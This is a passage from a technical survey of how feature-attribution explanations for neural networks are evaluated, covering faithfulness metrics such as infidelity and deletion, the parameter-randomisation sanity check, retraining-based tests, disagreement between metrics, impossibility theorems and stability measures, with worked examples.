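Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, separate metrics that use only the ranking of features, such as deletion and insertion, from those that use the scores themselves. Faithfulness correlation uses the scores. One picks many subsets $S$ of the features and sets each subset in turn to the baseline. If $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input after that change, the metric is

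$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g_i(x),\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big),$$

the correlation between the summed scores of the removed features and the fall in the output. A value of 1 is ideal. Doubling every score leaves a correlation unchanged, and when all the subsets are the same size, so does adding a constant to every score.

Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if, for every subset of exactly $n$ features, the summed scores equal the fall in the output when those features are removed. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness. Despite its name, the criterion has little to do with the sensitivity axiom or with sensitivity to small changes in the input. In the example, gradient times input satisfies it for $n = 1$, and integrated gradients for $n = 3$. No method could satisfy both, because $n = 1$ requires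 the scores to be $(6, 6, 1)$, which sum to 13, while $n = 3$ requires a sum of 7. In practice, Ancona and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between the summed scores and the fall in the output for subsets of each size.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any kind of change to the input. If $I$ is a random change, which one subtracts from $x$, infidelity is

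$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top g(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the bracketed term is the actual change. A value of zero is ideal. The formula suits scores that measure a slope, like the gradient. Integrated gradients and gradient times input already include the feature's value, so for these the summed scores of the removed features replace $I^\top g(x)$. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds of score.

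Removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone from the example lowers the output by 6, 6 or 1, respectively. Integrated gradients predicts drops of 3, 3 and 1, so its squared errors are 9, 9 and 0, and its infidelity is their average, 6. Gradient times input predicts all three drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Removing all three features together lowers the output by 7. Integrated gradients predicts this drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but gradient times input predicts 13 and has an infidelity of $(13 - 7)^2 = 36$.

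| Features removed | Falls in output | Infidelity of integrated gradients | Infidelity of gradient times input | Correlation, for both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6, 6, 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Two at a time | 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 12 | −1 |
| All three together | 7 | 0 | 36 | undefined |

The choice of what to remove reverses the ranking of the two methods. Correlation can't distinguish them, and it goes from perfect to the worst possible value when the subsets grow from one feature to two. This is again because of the product. The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ has the highest summed score, but removing both lowers the model's output no more than removing either one.

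Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. For any distribution of changes, one can find the explanation with the lowest infidelity by a least-squares fit, and familiar methods turn up as the answers:

- With tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation approaches the gradient.
- With removal of one feature at a time, the best score for each feature is the fall in output that its removal causes.
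- With removal of everything at once, any explanation that meets completeness is optimal.
- With random subsets weighted in a particular way, the best explanation is the Shapley value.

The choice of which input changes to test largely determines which explanation scores best. For images, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove whole squares, because a network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours. The explanation they fitted to square removal had an infidelity of 0.04 on ImageNet (lower is better), against 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for the gradient-based map. They acknowledge that it was bound to score best because it minimises infidelity.

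They also tested whether infidelity tracks what people learn from an explanation. Each test image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption, then asked 16 people to tell from the explanations which half a network was using. People were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity explanation. With the gradient, its smoothed version and integrated gradients, they were right 47% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. The result is encouraging, but the test rather favoured the metric. Infidelity was defined here by removing the left or right half of the image, so the lowest-infidelity explanation was designed around the same choice that people had to make.

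To resolve such disagreements, Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation would be best on ten metrics at once, including deletion, insertion and a correlation version of infidelity, and they train a network to approximate it. The proof assumes that a single set of scores gives the highest possible correlation for every collection of subsets. The three-feature function has no such set, because no ranking of its features is best on both deletion and insertion. When features interact, the metrics can conflict for good reasons, and training cannot resolve such conflicts.

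### Changing the decision, or keeping it

Robustness-S, which Jyoti and colleagues describe, avoids having to choose a baseline. Given a set $S$ of supposedly important features, it measures how far one must move those features, with all others fixed, to change the predicted class $y$:

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x + \delta) \ne y \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin S,$$

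where $F$ returns the predicted class. If the set is well chosen, a small change to it is enough, while the remaining features need a large one. One can plot the value for the top $k$ features as $k$ grows and take the area under the curve.

Suppose the three-feature function approves an application when its output is above 5. Bringing the output down from 7 to 5 requires lowering $x_1$ by 2/3, $x_2$ by 1 or $x_3$ by 2. Robustness-S therefore ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, as the gradient does, although removing either lowers the output by 6. It measures how easily a change in a feature could change the decision, which can differ from how much the feature contributes to the output. Finding the smallest change exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so testers rely on an attack algorithm, and a weak attack makes important features look unimportant.

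The smallest sufficient region works with what has to stay. Dabkowski and Gal draw the tightest rectangle around the salient part of an image, give only that crop to the network, and compute

$$s(a, p) = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the network's probability for the class. Lower is better. A crop of 20% that the network classifies with probability 0.8 scores $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$, and the whole image with probability 0.9 scores about 0.11. The floor of 0.05 prevents very small crops from winning on size alone. The metric works poorly when the evidence lies in opposite corners, since the rectangle then covers nearly everything. It also ignores the order of scores inside the rectangle and any evidence against the class.

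### Sparsity, localisation and agreement between models

Some common metrics measure useful properties that are not faithfulness. Sparsity is how far the total score concentrates on a few features. Jyoti and colleagues give the Gini index as the usual measure. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest as $c_{(1)}, \dots, c_{(d)}$, it is

$$1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{d - k + \frac{1}{2}}{d}.$$

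The sparsity measure is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has the whole score. Because that feature could be the wrong one, a sparser explanation isn't necessarily more believable. On the example, gradient times input is slightly sparser than integrated gradients (0.26 against 0.19), but this is no reason to trust it.

How much sparsity matters depends on the reader. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) points out that people can take in a whole image at a glance, but a security analyst cannot check a large set of program features at once. The paper also shows a snippet of source code in which LRP counted two variables as evidence for a vulnerability and LIME counted them as evidence against it. An analyst could not rely on both explanations, even if both were short enough to read.

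Localisation metrics compare a map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. The pointing game measures how often a map's highest-scored pixel lies inside the box. *RISE* reports such results, but the metric treats useful context outside the box as a mistake, as with the butterfly and its leaf. Wang and Wang trained a simple linear model on handwritten digits, so that its true reasoning was known, and its explanations scored 100% on the pointing game. They then changed the weights for the top-left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every class. The predictions and the accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same, and the explanation was still exact, but the pointing-game score fell to 0%. A localisation score depends on both the network and the explanation, so a low score may come from a faithful explanation of a network that uses unexpected pixels.

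Fel and colleagues compare explanations across several networks, each trained with a different fold of the data left out. They measure the distance between the explanations that two networks get for the same image. Mean generalisability is $1/(1 + \bar\delta)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average distance when both networks classify the image correctly. Relative consistency measures how well a distance threshold separates these pairs of explanations from pairs in which only one network is right, with 1 meaning perfect separation. An explanation method that ignored the network would have perfect generalisability but poor relative consistency, because no threshold could separate the two kinds of pair. However, networks can reach the same correct answer in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

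### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. They proposed a test that such maps should fail, which is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't help anyone who wants to know what the network has learned.

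They ran the test on several networks, from small digit classifiers to Inception v3, a large ImageNet model. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, until nothing learned remained. In a variant, they randomised a single layer each time and left the others as trained. After each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, and measures of visual similarity such as the structural similarity index (SSIM). In a second test they trained new networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so a useful explanation should look different for them.

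Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU in the backward pass, barely changed even when every weight was random. They did change with shuffled labels, but still highlighted most of the digit.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. After many layers had been randomised, the bird was still visible in the explanations for a photograph of a junco, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape remains visible even when the input is multiplied by random numbers. Yeh and colleagues found the same difference when they randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50, where the correlation for integrated gradients was 0.18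 with signs and 0.61 without.

Critics have questioned the comparison, the choice of task and the randomisation itself. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) notes that Adebayo and colleagues never say whether integrated gradients passes. Sundararajan and Taly replied that it passes if one keeps the signs of its scores, which carry meaning. That seems right for the numerical scores, but many displays show only absolute values, and people who look at those could still mistake a random network for a trained one.

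Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the tasks used in the original checks. In a picture of a single digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a random network and a trained one may have similar maps that are both reasonable. They designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. The evidence is largely example images, but it shows that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the network entirely. It doesn't contradict the original finding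 that, on ordinary photographs, the method's maps look much the same for trained and random networks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, begin by showing that two tests rank explanation methods in roughly opposite orders. In one test, they replaced the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches and measured the fall in the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, but the order was roughly reversed on the randomisation test. Several of these researchers had helped to create LRP, so they had a stake in how it ranked, but their explanations for the conflict don't depend on that.

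The first is that noisy maps score well. SSIM contains a term for the covariance of two maps, and two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is nearly the lowest possible. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may score well partly for reasons unrelated to the network's weights.

Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can make the grass matter, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons tend to stay influential too. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer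 unchanged. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar as well.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, but that researchers should not use it to rank the methods that pass. This limit is sensible and preserves the test's main use, since an edge detector still fails.

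Later versions change what testers compare. Hedström and colleagues proposed a cheaper one, which *REPEAT* (2024) adopts because the original takes so much computing. One randomises the whole network once and measures the relative rise in the explanation's complexity,

$$\frac{\xi(g_R(x)) - \xi(g(x))}{\xi(g(x))},$$

where $g_R$ explains the random network and $\xi$ measures how disordered the scores are, for example by their entropy. Pure noise no longer wins, since it is as disordered before as after. But a map that moved to entirely different pixels without becoming more disordered would score zero as well. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses this version alongside the random-logit test, which keeps the network and compares the explanation for the predicted class with the explanation for another class. The two should differ, though they may look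 alike if a single object dominates both.

Randomising a network's layers can also test the metrics. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), infidelity rose sharply once two or three layers were randomised, while maximum sensitivity, a measure of stability, hardly changed for any method. An explanation can therefore score well on stability even if the network has learned nothing.

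### Matching the metric to the question

The right metric depends on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. An insurer that must account for the whole premium needs scores that add up to it, so it should measure infidelity with all features removed together. Integrated gradients would do well on that measure. A customer who wants to know how much one late payment added to the premium needs the effect of removing that feature alone. For this purpose, gradient times input would be the better method on the three-feature function.

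| What someone wants to know | Suitable metric | What they must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation depend on what the network learned? | Parameter randomisation, as pass or fail | Whether users will see the signs of the scores |
| Do the top-ranked features drive the output? | Deletion and insertion | What replaces a removed feature |
| Can the scores predict the effect of a change? | Infidelity | Which changes matter in practice |
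| Which features could most easily tip the decision? | Robustness-S | How to measure the size of a change |
| Is this part of the image enough for the decision? | Smallest sufficient region | Whether the evidence lies in one place |
| Can an analyst check the explanation in the time available? | Gini index | Whether the explanation is faithful |
| Does the network use the object itself? | Pointing game | Whether the explanation is faithful |

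Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users often ask why the network chose one class over another, such as a husky over a shih-tzu. None of these metrics covers that question. Fur may be good evidence for "husky" without helping to rule out the other breed. A map that highlights fur could still get an excellent deletion score, because deletion tracks only the probability of the predicted class. Elisha and colleagues instead remove the top-scored pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and track the probability of the rejected class minus that of the predicted class. This difference should rise quickly if the map highlights what separates the two breeds. They propose similar metrics for broader questions, such as why the network predicted a dog at all.

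## Testing whether the faithfulness metrics can be trusted

A deletion curve can fall merely because removing pixels produces images unlike any the network saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

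The arrangement of the masked pixels also affects the result. Wang and Wang, who found that random masking can beat Grad-CAM on such a curve, also masked a random selection of the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels (out of about 50,000) that Grad-CAM scored highest. The output fell faster than when pixels were masked in Grad-CAM's own order or at random across the whole image. Grad-CAM had apparently found important pixels, but masking them in solid blocks hid this. Gradient maps beat Grad-CAM in the same tests, probably in part because their highest-scoring pixels are scattered.

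### Retraining, filling in and fine-tuning

Remove and Retrain (ROAR), the remedy that Hooker and colleagues proposed, has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels with the average colour. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching test set. A good attribution should lower it more than random removal does.

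The test requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

The standard methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) all did worse than random removal at every level, and no better than an edge filter that ignores the network. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

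*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, chosen because retraining takes so much computation. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. This may be a warning about the metric, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that a retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot infer the middle of a large hole. If so, ROAR errs in the opposite direction from deletion without retraining, which favours scattered maps.

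A more basic objection is that ROAR tests retrained networks rather than the network being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the retrained networks reveal more about which features matter in the dataset than about the original network. Suppose a network reads a caption and ignores the picture. An exact attribution would highlight the caption, but a network retrained without it would learn to use the picture, and accuracy might not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence for an attribution, while the absence of a fall is ambiguous. They test several removal levels, hoping to see a sudden drop once all the redundant features are gone.

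In 2022, Rong and colleagues pointed out that the shape of the removed region can also leak information. If a map outlines a bird, removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the hole hard to see by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They then test the original network without retraining it, which takes far less computation. However, smoothly filled regions still differ from those in real photographs, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD as well.

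Zheng and colleagues proposed F-Fidelity in 2024. It fine-tunes the network once on inputs with random features removed. The test then removes only a random part of the highest-scored features, and never a larger share of the input than in fine-tuning, so the test inputs resemble ones the network has seen. The same fine-tuned network serves every attribution method, and because the removals in fine-tuning are random, they can't reveal the shape of any attribution map. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the metric tests the explanation on a modified version of the original network. Testers should at least check that the two networks agree on intact inputs.

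Transformers allow a simpler solution, because they divide an image into patches and attention masking can make them skip chosen patches without replacing them. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) chooses a replacement by experiment. It replaces random features with each candidate and keeps the one that harms the model's performance least, on the reasoning that every candidate removes the same information, so any extra harm comes from the altered input being unfamiliar to the model. This is sensible but not conclusive, because a replacement that leaves some of the information behind would also do little harm.

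Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, test explanations without altering inputs. For tabular data, they find the real records most similar to the one being explained, comparing only the features that the explanation scored highest, and check whether the model's predictions for those records match its prediction for the original. But the test measures association, so an explanation could pass after giving a high score to postcode, which the model ignores, if postcode closely tracks income, which the model uses.

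### How far the metrics agree

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychological testing to faithfulness metrics. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, an explanation method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another, and some metrics depended heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in order of their scores, in steps of 5%, and computed the area under the confidence curve on 116 test scans, where a lower area is better. They repeated this with four ways of removing a patch.

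| What replaces a patch | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value darker than anything in the scans | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| A value brighter than anything in the scans | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.409 |
| The darkest value in the same scan | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.476 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.512 |

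HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their results support a narrower claim. The same two methods lead in every row, and the gaps between them are well within the confidence intervals. The replacement does affect whether the test can distinguish a map from random scores. With the extreme dark value it barely can, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random.

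The class being explained made a larger difference. The attention weights in the transformer's last layer give the same map for every class. On deletion with attention masking, where lower is better, this map scored 0.407, worse than Grad-CAM for a single class (0.336) but better than a version of Grad-CAM averaged over the three classes (0.475). The second comparison is fairer because neither map is specific to one class, though the averaged version also used absolute gradients, so averaging may not explain the whole change in Grad-CAM's score. These results come from one model with an accuracy of only 57%, but comparing a map for one class with a map for no particular class is unfair for any model.

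DocXEval, a much broader study by Saifullah and colleagues, applied 13 attribution methods to models that read documents such as forms and receipts, graded the explanations with 17 metrics on eight datasets, and correlated the rankings from different metrics. Five metrics based on removing features, including faithfulness correlation and a deletion-style curve, correlated strongly with one another. Sensitivity-$n$ correlated moderately, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the others.

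The two outliers, Monotonicity and Infidelity, barely distinguished between the explanation methods, rather than ranking them differently. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test of whether the output changes steadily in one direction, and even the slightest noise made nearly every explanation fail. Infidelity, in a version that adds random noise to the input, gave most methods almost identical scores. This makes both metrics useless in that setting, but it isn't evidence against the metrics that do distinguish between methods.

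Agreement among the other five metrics does not show that they are right either. They all replaced features with the same baselines, so any error from the strange inputs this creates would affect all five. Occlusion, the method that came out best overall, computes its scores by replacing patches with those same baselines. Rawal and colleagues point out that, more generally, one can choose the perturbations so that a metric of this kind gives SHAP or LIME a perfect score.

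Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, ran reliability checks on uncertainty attributions, which score how much each feature contributes to a network's uncertainty rather than to its prediction. They used measurements of wines and images of handwritten digits, with 100 test inputs in each of five rounds. Two of their metrics were both meant to measure whether added uncertainty shows up in the attribution. One pushes a feature to an unusual value and checks whether its rank rises, and the other compares the attribution with an approximate formula. The correlation between the two was close to zero.

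They also checked whether each metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on different inputs. Agreement was high for the formula-based metric, at 0.862 on the wine data and 0.847 on the digits, where 1 is perfect. It was near zero for the rank-based metric on the digits, so the method ranked best would depend on which digits were tested.

Schiller and colleagues also check whether a metric ranks inputs in a similar order whichever attribution method it scores. A deletion-style metric did so on the wine data (0.821) but not on the digits. They treat low agreement as a flaw in the metric, but it could equally mean that different methods fail on different images, which a good metric should detect.

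### Models whose workings are known

Disagreement shows that some metric is wrong without showing which. To find out, one can test metrics on a model simple enough that its true explanation is known. Hooker and colleagues did this for ROAR with artificial data:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0.$$

Each input $x$ has 16 features. The hidden number $z$ decides the label, $\eta$ is noise shared by all the features, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features depend on $z$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone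 and only informative ones were left to remove. They count this as a success for ROAR.

The example also shows that ROAR can miss features a model relies on. The twelve other features reveal the shared noise $\eta$, and a least-squares model generally gives them non-zero weights to subtract this noise from the four informative features. Removing the twelve therefore damages that model, as deletion correctly indicated. ROAR was correct about the data, which is what the experiment's "true" ranking described.

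Even a fully known linear model has more than one correct ranking of its features. For $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 6)$, the weights $(3, 1)$ rank $x_1$ first, but the contributions (weight times value) are $(3, 6)$ and rank $x_2$ first. Wang and Wang observe that a deletion test favours the contributions, because deleting a feature removes its whole contribution.

Comparing explanations with a known answer can also be too coarse. Rawal and colleagues consider two linear models, one with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights 0.5 and 0.3. Common metrics that compare only the order and signs of the features give an explanation the same score whichever model it is checked against, although the first feature matters relatively less in the second model.

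For deep networks, the closest thing to a known correct explanation is a planted shortcut. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, which inserts a word that gives away the label, verifies that the trained network relies on it, and checks whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. A method that misses the word has failed a test it should pass, but finding the word shows only that the method can detect a strong, isolated cue. It does not show that the method can rank the many weak, overlapping cues in an ordinary photograph.

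### What a score can't tell you about a change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether even perfectly computed attributions could answer a practical question, such as whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower a loan applicant's chances. The theorem covers complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

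Suppose a model has one feature, with baseline 0 and input 2, so that completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(2) - f(0)$. Model A is $f(t) = t$. Model B rises from 0 to 3 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 for every further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so both give the feature a score of 2. But increasing the feature from its input value raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart. If they answer "it rises" with probability $p$, they are right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$, which is no better than guessing at the same rate without the score.

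The general theorem has the same form. Call the two kinds of behaviour that the user wants to tell apart the null and the alternative. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer on the worst model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Then for every rule based only on the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the small neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black image normally does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with freely chosen straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this. The plain gradient escapes the theorem because it isn't complete. It is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove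 that it reliably detects whether a model responds to a feature when the change is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that attributions also fail outside worst cases like model B, which training on real data may rarely produce. First, they prove that for a simple family of random polynomials, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could identify if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They determined the correct answers by moving each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did better on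 images.

The theorem leaves some uses of attributions intact. Someone who wants to divide the difference from a baseline among the features can still do so. The theorem also does not affect linear models, or users who can rule out models like B on other grounds. Sarpong and Commey misleadingly describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties at once. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores.

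*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a feature ranking cannot always be both faithful to each model and the same across models. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must then change between models, and a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them unless it leaves the two features unranked. The proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

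To answer a question about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. They used 20 altered copies per feature to get their correct answers, which takes little compute for a loan application but a lot for every pixel of an image. The altered copies should also be plausible, or the problem of strange inputs returns.

### What an evaluator should report

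Sarpong and Commey's checklist for studies that use additive attributions has ten items in three groups. The first group covers the question: the model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; and the baseline. The second covers the method: how it represents absent features; its path or sampling scheme; the axioms it satisfies; and its approximation error and random seeds. The third covers the evidence: a randomisation check; at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric; and the known failures that might apply.

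Their example for an image classifier shows the level of detail they want. It specifies a ResNet-50, the score before conversion to a probability, a baseline blurred by 30 pixels, 200 integration steps with an error below 1%, and an insertion score of 0.74. But a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. No item requires the score of a random attribution or a measure of how much results vary between inputs. Also, the items on baselines and absent features describe the attribution method, but the metric may remove features differently.

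Schiller and colleagues recommend Quantus, a software toolkit that they say has over 30 metrics. They cite a comparison in which it covered six of twelve desirable properties of explanations, more than any other toolkit compared. A toolkit makes a calculation repeatable, but the user still has to choose the settings, and these can differ between two uses of the same metric. For example, the version of infidelity that failed in DocXEval added noise to the input, while the version that Yeh and colleagues preferred for images removes whole squares of the image.

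The evidence on metrics suggests that a faithfulness score should come with at least five details:

- **The perturbation.** State the size of the removed regions, the number removed at each step, and whether anyone retrained or fine-tuned the network.
- **The replacement value.** Give results for at least two, one of them chosen to keep the inputs familiar.
- **The class and the output.** Say whether the map and the curve concern the predicted class or the true one, which differ whenever the model is wrong. Wang and Wang advise tracking the class score instead of accuracy, because removing a pixel can lower a rival class's score even more and leave the decision unchanged.
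- **A random attribution.** Run it through the same test. If the explanation doesn't clearly beat it, the test has found no evidence of faithfulness.
- **The spread across inputs.** Give confidence intervals and results for relevant subgroups. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, for example, found that their method's lead in locating objects was 8.1% to 20.6% for targets that filled less than a tenth of the image, but 4.5% for those that filled more than a third.

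In this form, the main MRI result would be that Grad-CAM maps for a single class scored 0.336 (95% interval 0.314 to 0.358) on deletion with attention masking in steps of 5%, tested on 116 scans, compared with 0.512 (0.479 to 0.546) for random scores.

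## Measuring how much an explanation changes

A stability score compares two explanations, unlike a faithfulness score, which evaluates one. Computing a stability score requires choosing which two explanations to compare and how to measure the distance between them.

### Which explanations to compare

The most demanding option is to compare an input's explanation with those of all other inputs within a small distance. There are too many to check, so testers search for the worst case. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* does this with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Each search was limited to 200 explanations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slow. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly indistinguishable copy with a very different gradient map, although the network's confidence only fell from 0.7308 to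 0.7307.

Testing an explanation with random noise takes less computation than searching for the perturbation that changes it most. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score based on the average change in the explanation under small Gaussian noise, where 1 means no change. The score suits a user worried about a noisy camera rather than an attacker.

Small changes make little sense for categories such as the type of a criminal charge. So for COMPAS, a table of US defendants' records, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* compares each person's explanation only with those of similar people among the roughly 600 in the test set. This is easy to compute, but a person with no close neighbours gets no useful score.

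The two explanations can also come from the same input, because methods such as LIME and SHAP sample at random. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times per input and treated each feature's scores as a distribution. They measure how far two such distributions $p$ and $q$ are apart by

$$1 - \frac{\int \min(p(t), q(t))\,dt}{\int \max(p(t), q(t))\,dt},$$

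which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if its top $k$ features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. On four datasets with a random forest as the model, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of the inputs. The gradient involves no sampling, so it would get a perfect score however much it varied from one input to the next. Repeated runs therefore can't replace comparisons between inputs.

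Another approach is to keep the input the same and change the model. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares explanation maps from a network before and after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

### Distances between two maps

Write $a$ and $b$ for two explanations with $d$ scores each. Six measures are in common use:

- The L2 distance is $\|a - b\|_2$, the square root of the summed squared differences.
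- Cosine similarity is $a \cdot b / (\|a\|_2\|b\|_2)$. It is 1 if the maps differ only in overall scale.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the maps:

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}.$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero, and identical maps score 1.

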